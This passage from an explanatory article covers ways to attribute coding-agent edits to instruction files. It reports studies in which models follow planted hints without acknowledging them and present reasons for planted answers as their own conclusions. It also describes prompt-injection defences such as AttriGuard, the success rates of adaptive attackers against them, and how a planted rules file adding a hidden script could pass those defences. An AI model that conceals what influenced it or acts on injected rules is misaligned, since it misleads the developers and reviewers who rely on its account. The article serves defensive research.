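Training can also change how a model writes when it follows a hint without acknowledging it. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. After the first stage of instruction training, the model often noticed that its own result disagreed with the planted answer and wrote that it was giving way. After the next stage, it followed fewer hints but more often constructed an argument for the planted answer and presented that answer as its own conclusion. The coding equivalent would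 be a reply explaining that the logging call makes failures easier to diagnose. That may be true and a good reason for the call, even if the assistant added the call for a different reason.

A trace can also mention the planted metadata without acknowledging the hint. At the final training stage, 76% of the OLMo traces that the judge classed as concealing the hint still named the metadata somewhere. Many justified the answer with a different part of it, a success rate.

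### How far this applies to code

Two other studies go beyond multiple-choice answers. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited one factor in a scenario and compared the model's decision and stated rationale before and after. Some edits changed decisions substantially, but the models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, didn't mention them in their rationales. They mentioned some kinds of edit far more than others. Most rules in an instruction file are prose, and the study notes that a changed number is easier to name than a change in the prose.

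*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted an instruction in the model's reasoning to leave out something the answer would normally include, such as Einstein's name. The planted text changed the output, but the model did not acknowledge its influence. Rules that forbid something work similarly, and they leave nothing in the diff for a reviewer to ask about.

An edit made under a rules file still differs from all of these cases. A planted hint is usually wrong, so following it conflicts with answering correctly, while a logging rule is a legitimate instruction that the model is supposed to follow. Disclosure could be rarer for such a rule, because following it is routine, or more common, because there is no reason to conceal it. A test answer is also a single letter influenced by a single hint, whereas an edit may run to hundreds of lines written under dozens of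 rules. The experiments are good evidence that a model's account of its reasons can be incomplete, but they don't show how often this happens with coding agents.

Xu and Wu applied the same with-and-without comparison to real edits. With the extra sentence giving the existing code precedence, the share of Claude Code's choices that matched that code rose from 7.5% to 94.4%, and Codex CLI's share rose from 0.8% to 88.3%. Nothing else differed between the conditions, so the sentence caused the change. The judge checked whether replies mentioned the conflict, but not whether they gave the sentence as the reason for the agent's choice.

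### Rerunning the task without the rule

To apply the same approach to the logging call, someone restores the project to its earlier state, deletes the logging rule from AGENTS.md, repeats the request and checks whether the new function logs its outside calls. This method, attribution by intervention, doesn't rely on the model's self-reports.

Suppose the logging call appears in 18 of 20 runs with the rule and in 1 of 20 without it. The rule raises the rate from 5% to 90%. If those rates are accurate, about one of the 20 runs with the rule would have contained the call anyway, so at least 17 of the 18 calls exist because of the rule. The test can't identify which call, if any, would have appeared anyway, so it gives only a probability that the rule caused the developer's particular call.

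With 20 runs on each side, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 93 points. That is good enough here, but smaller effects are harder to detect. If the call appears in 12 of 20 runs with the rule and 8 of 20 without it, the rule may have had no effect. If every run has a 50% chance of containing the call, the number of runs that contain it will differ by four or more between two sets of 20 about 27% of the time. A single pair of runs is even weaker evidence, because with the same 50% chance, the call would appear with the rule and not without it in a quarter of pairs.

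The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same edit. When the agent runs without the rule, it might choose a different library or split the function in two, so the lines of the two versions may not match. Checking for the behaviour is more useful, in this case whether the function writes to the log when it contacts the outside service.

Finding the rule that caused an edit can take many runs when nobody knows which one to test first. If a file has 24 rules, about the average that Voria and colleagues found, testing each with 20 runs, plus 20 runs of the complete file, takes 500 runs. At ten minutes a run, that is more than 80 hours of agent time to explain one line. With a 5% false-positive rate per test, the 24 tests will also wrongly implicate about one rule on average. Removing half of the remaining candidates in each round would find the rule in about five rounds, or 100 runs,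 provided that only one rule is responsible.

Sometimes two are. Say AGENTS.md requires logging and the developer's personal file separately asks for "a record of every network request". The results might look like this:

| Rules present | Runs with the logging call |
|---|---|
| Both | 19 of 20 |
| Only the one in AGENTS.md | 18 of 20 |
| Only the one in the personal file | 18 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 20 |

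Deleting either rule alone lowers the count by one run, which is easily within chance, but the last row shows that the two rules together have a large effect. A researcher who removed rules one at a time would miss this effect and conclude that neither rule mattered.

One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a rule's effect over every order in which the rules could be added. Each rule here raises the rate by 85 points if added first and by 5 if added second, so each gets 45 of the 90 points. An exact calculation requires testing every combination of rules, and 24 rules have more than 16 million combinations, so researchers approximate it.

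### Replaying an action with outside text weakened

AttriGuard, published in March 2026, applies an intervention while the agent is working. It is a defence against planted instructions in web pages, emails and other text that tools return. Before each tool call, it tests whether the agent would still make the call if that text could inform it but not direct it:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
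2. A second model rewrites everything the tools have returned. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text asks for one to be sent.
3. The original model receives the user's request, its own earlier actions and the rewritten text, and proposes its next step again.
4. If the same call appears, AttriGuard lets the original one run. If the tool is the same but the details differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks it.

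Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents the second run from drifting onto a different course, which would make the two calls impossible to compare. The quantity that He and colleagues would ideally measure is

control effect = log P(call | full text) − log P(call | text that cannot direct the agent)

With the probabilities from the logging example, 0.90 and 0.05, the score would be log 18, or about 2.9. A call that outside text did not influence would score about 0. These probabilities are generally not available from commercial models, so AttriGuard runs one replay and checks whether the model still makes the call.

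He and colleagues tested the defence mainly on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues also used. No attack succeeded across 882 attack cases, four models and four standard attacks. Without the defence, the Important message attack succeeded in 33% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a sample of 61 cases, an attacker who knew how the defence worked and could try 200 times per case succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. Tasks took about three times as long with the defence as without it.

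AttriGuard replays each call only once, so it can block legitimate calls by mistake. If each legitimate call had a 95% chance of being allowed, a task with 18 calls would avoid a wrongful block only about 40% of the time. AgentDojo's travel tasks can require that many calls, and Llama completed roughly 20% fewer of these tasks with AttriGuard on.

The successful attacks all tried to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for research on the user's task. Many planted changes to code can also look like part of the user's request, such as a logging call inside a requested function or an extra script on a requested web page. He and colleagues also expect code-only settings to be harder, because the content the agent needs and the text that directs it can have the same form.

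### Scoring each part of the history

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method for finding which earlier text in a finished session made the agent's action likely. The method first reveals the session to the model one component at a time, such as a user message, a tool result or a retrieved memory. After each component, it calculates the probability that the model would take the action it eventually took. The component that raises the log probability most gets the highest score.

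The method then scores the sentences within that component by adding two measures. *Drop* is how far the log probability falls when the sentence is removed. *Hold* compares the log probability given the sentence alone with that given the full text:

score = [log P(full text) − log P(without the sentence)] + [log P(sentence alone) − log P(full text)]

The two full-text terms cancel, leaving log P(sentence alone) − log P(without the sentence). If the request stays in place throughout, the probability is 0.90 with either logging rule alone and 0.90 with either one removed, so both rules score 0. A rule about indentation gives 0.05 alone and 0.95 when removed, so it scores about −2.9. Both logging rules rank far above the irrelevant indentation rule, whereas Drop by itself would barely separate them.

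Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight sessions they had designed, all run with Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a financial assistant that was supposed to favour frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring sentence came from an earlier message in which the user reported earning $800 thanks to an expensive laptop. In 94% of cases, all five human annotators had marked the method's top sentence, compared with 81% when sentences were scored by removing them one at a time. The result is promising, but the test was very small, and the annotators were judging which sentences had probably influenced the model. The figure therefore measures agreement with human judgment, not how often the method found the actual cause.

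The first stage is less reliable for instruction files. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md before the user's request, and until the request appears, the model is very unlikely to write an exchange-rate function, with or without logging. The probability jumps when the request appears, so the first stage would attribute the edit mostly to the request, even though the rule had shaped it.

Results from a larger benchmark fit this concern. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (August 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues labelled one main cause in each of 1,351 agent sessions. They then compared step-by-step scoring with *leave-one-out*, which removes one component at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes.

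| Action to explain | Step-by-step scoring ranked the labelled cause first | Leave-one-out ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All sessions scored | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Step-by-step scoring did best on ordinary tasks, where the user's request is often the labelled cause, and did poorly elsewhere. Both methods did worse as the distance between cause and action grew. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the cause 85.2% of the time when it came immediately before the action and 36.8% when it came earlier. An instruction file that loads at launch may come dozens of steps before the edit it affects.

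A language model helped write the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some sessions have other plausible explanations. When leave-one-out disagrees with a label, the label could be wrong, because removing text tests its effect more directly than reading the session does.

### Different questions about the same action

One edit can have several causes, each responsible for a different part. The exchange-rate function exists because the developer asked for it, and it logs its calls because of an instruction in AGENTS.md. A method that names only one main cause could correctly name the request and still not help the developer, who already knows what they asked for.

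*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes a question about an agent's action as part of its input. In the paper's example, a customer-service agent cancels a flight booking. For the question "Which policy governed this action?", the method identifies a rule about passenger numbers, while for a question about the reservation number it identifies the customer's message.

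A method from September 2026 doesn't need access to the model that acted. A small open model reads the session and chooses between the real action and a version without the detail being traced. The method measures how sensitive this choice is to each earlier word, gives more weight to words related to the question, and ranks the session's steps. Three small models do this separately. If all three rank the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise, another language model picks from their top candidates.

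Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 questions about sessions from AgentDojo and a customer-service benchmark. On the 1,041 questions reserved for the main test, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the session directly. The system took about 7 seconds per question, while Claude took about 14. Replacing a question with one about a different aspect of the same action made the original source rank much lower.

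This comes closest to what the developer wants to know, but it doesn't establish a cause. Liu and colleagues say they trace the basis for an action in the visible history, not the computation inside the model. If AGENTS.md requires logging and the model would have logged the call anyway, the rule is still the correct answer to "Which policy governed this?" The benchmark also has exactly one source for every question, so it doesn't test whether the system can recognise when no instruction was responsible.

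None of the four studies reports results for code edits made under an instruction file:

| Work | Instruction files | Code edits |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Only if they arrive as tool output | Not tested |
| Qian and colleagues | Could be scored as part of the input, but not tested | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | System instructions, configuration and skills are possible causes, with no separate results | Coding is among the environments, with no separate results |
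| Liu and colleagues | Customer-service policies are the nearest equivalent | Not tested; the actions are mostly tool calls in service and office tasks |

Agents usually edit files through tool calls too. But these methods generally explain the whole call, while a developer who asks about one logging line needs an explanation of only that part.

### Why a planted rule would pass

AttriGuard assumes that an attacker can't change the user's message or the system prompt, so it rewrites only what tools return. Because Claude Code and Codex CLI deliver instruction files in a user message, a rule planted in such a file would appear unchanged in both the original run and the replay. Both runs would probably follow the rule, so the replay would make the tool call again and AttriGuard would treat the edit as something the user wanted. In a case like Pillar's, where a rules file called for an extra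 script, AttriGuard would compare two pages that both contain the script.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary. It treats the system prompt and the software running on the user's machine as trusted, and shared documents, emails and notes from outside as untrusted. Each time a tool returns something, the defence reruns the agent's next step with altered tool content. No attack succeeded in the paper's AgentDojo tests. A planted AGENTS.md also comes from outside, but the harness can load it before the agent's first tool call, and so before the first rerun.

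If AttriGuard distrusted instruction files as well, it could block edits that the team had explicitly asked for. Gemini CLI already delivers some of these files inside tool output, where AttriGuard would turn "Log every call" into a statement that the text calls for logging. The replay might then leave the logging out, which could lead AttriGuard to block the edit. Legitimate and planted rules are both meant to change what the agent does, so a test of cause can't tell them apart. He and colleagues accept this limit for cases where the user hands decisions over to outside content, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". They write that attribution alone cannot verify that such content is authentic.

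The same kind of test could inform the user instead of blocking the agent. A harness could repeat the request without the instruction file and mark whatever appears only when the file is present. For Pillar's web page, this would probably mark the line that loads the script, and the user could decide whether it belonged there. Ruling out chance differences would take several runs. An instruction in the file not to mention the script wouldn't affect the test, because the test doesn't rely on the model to mention it.
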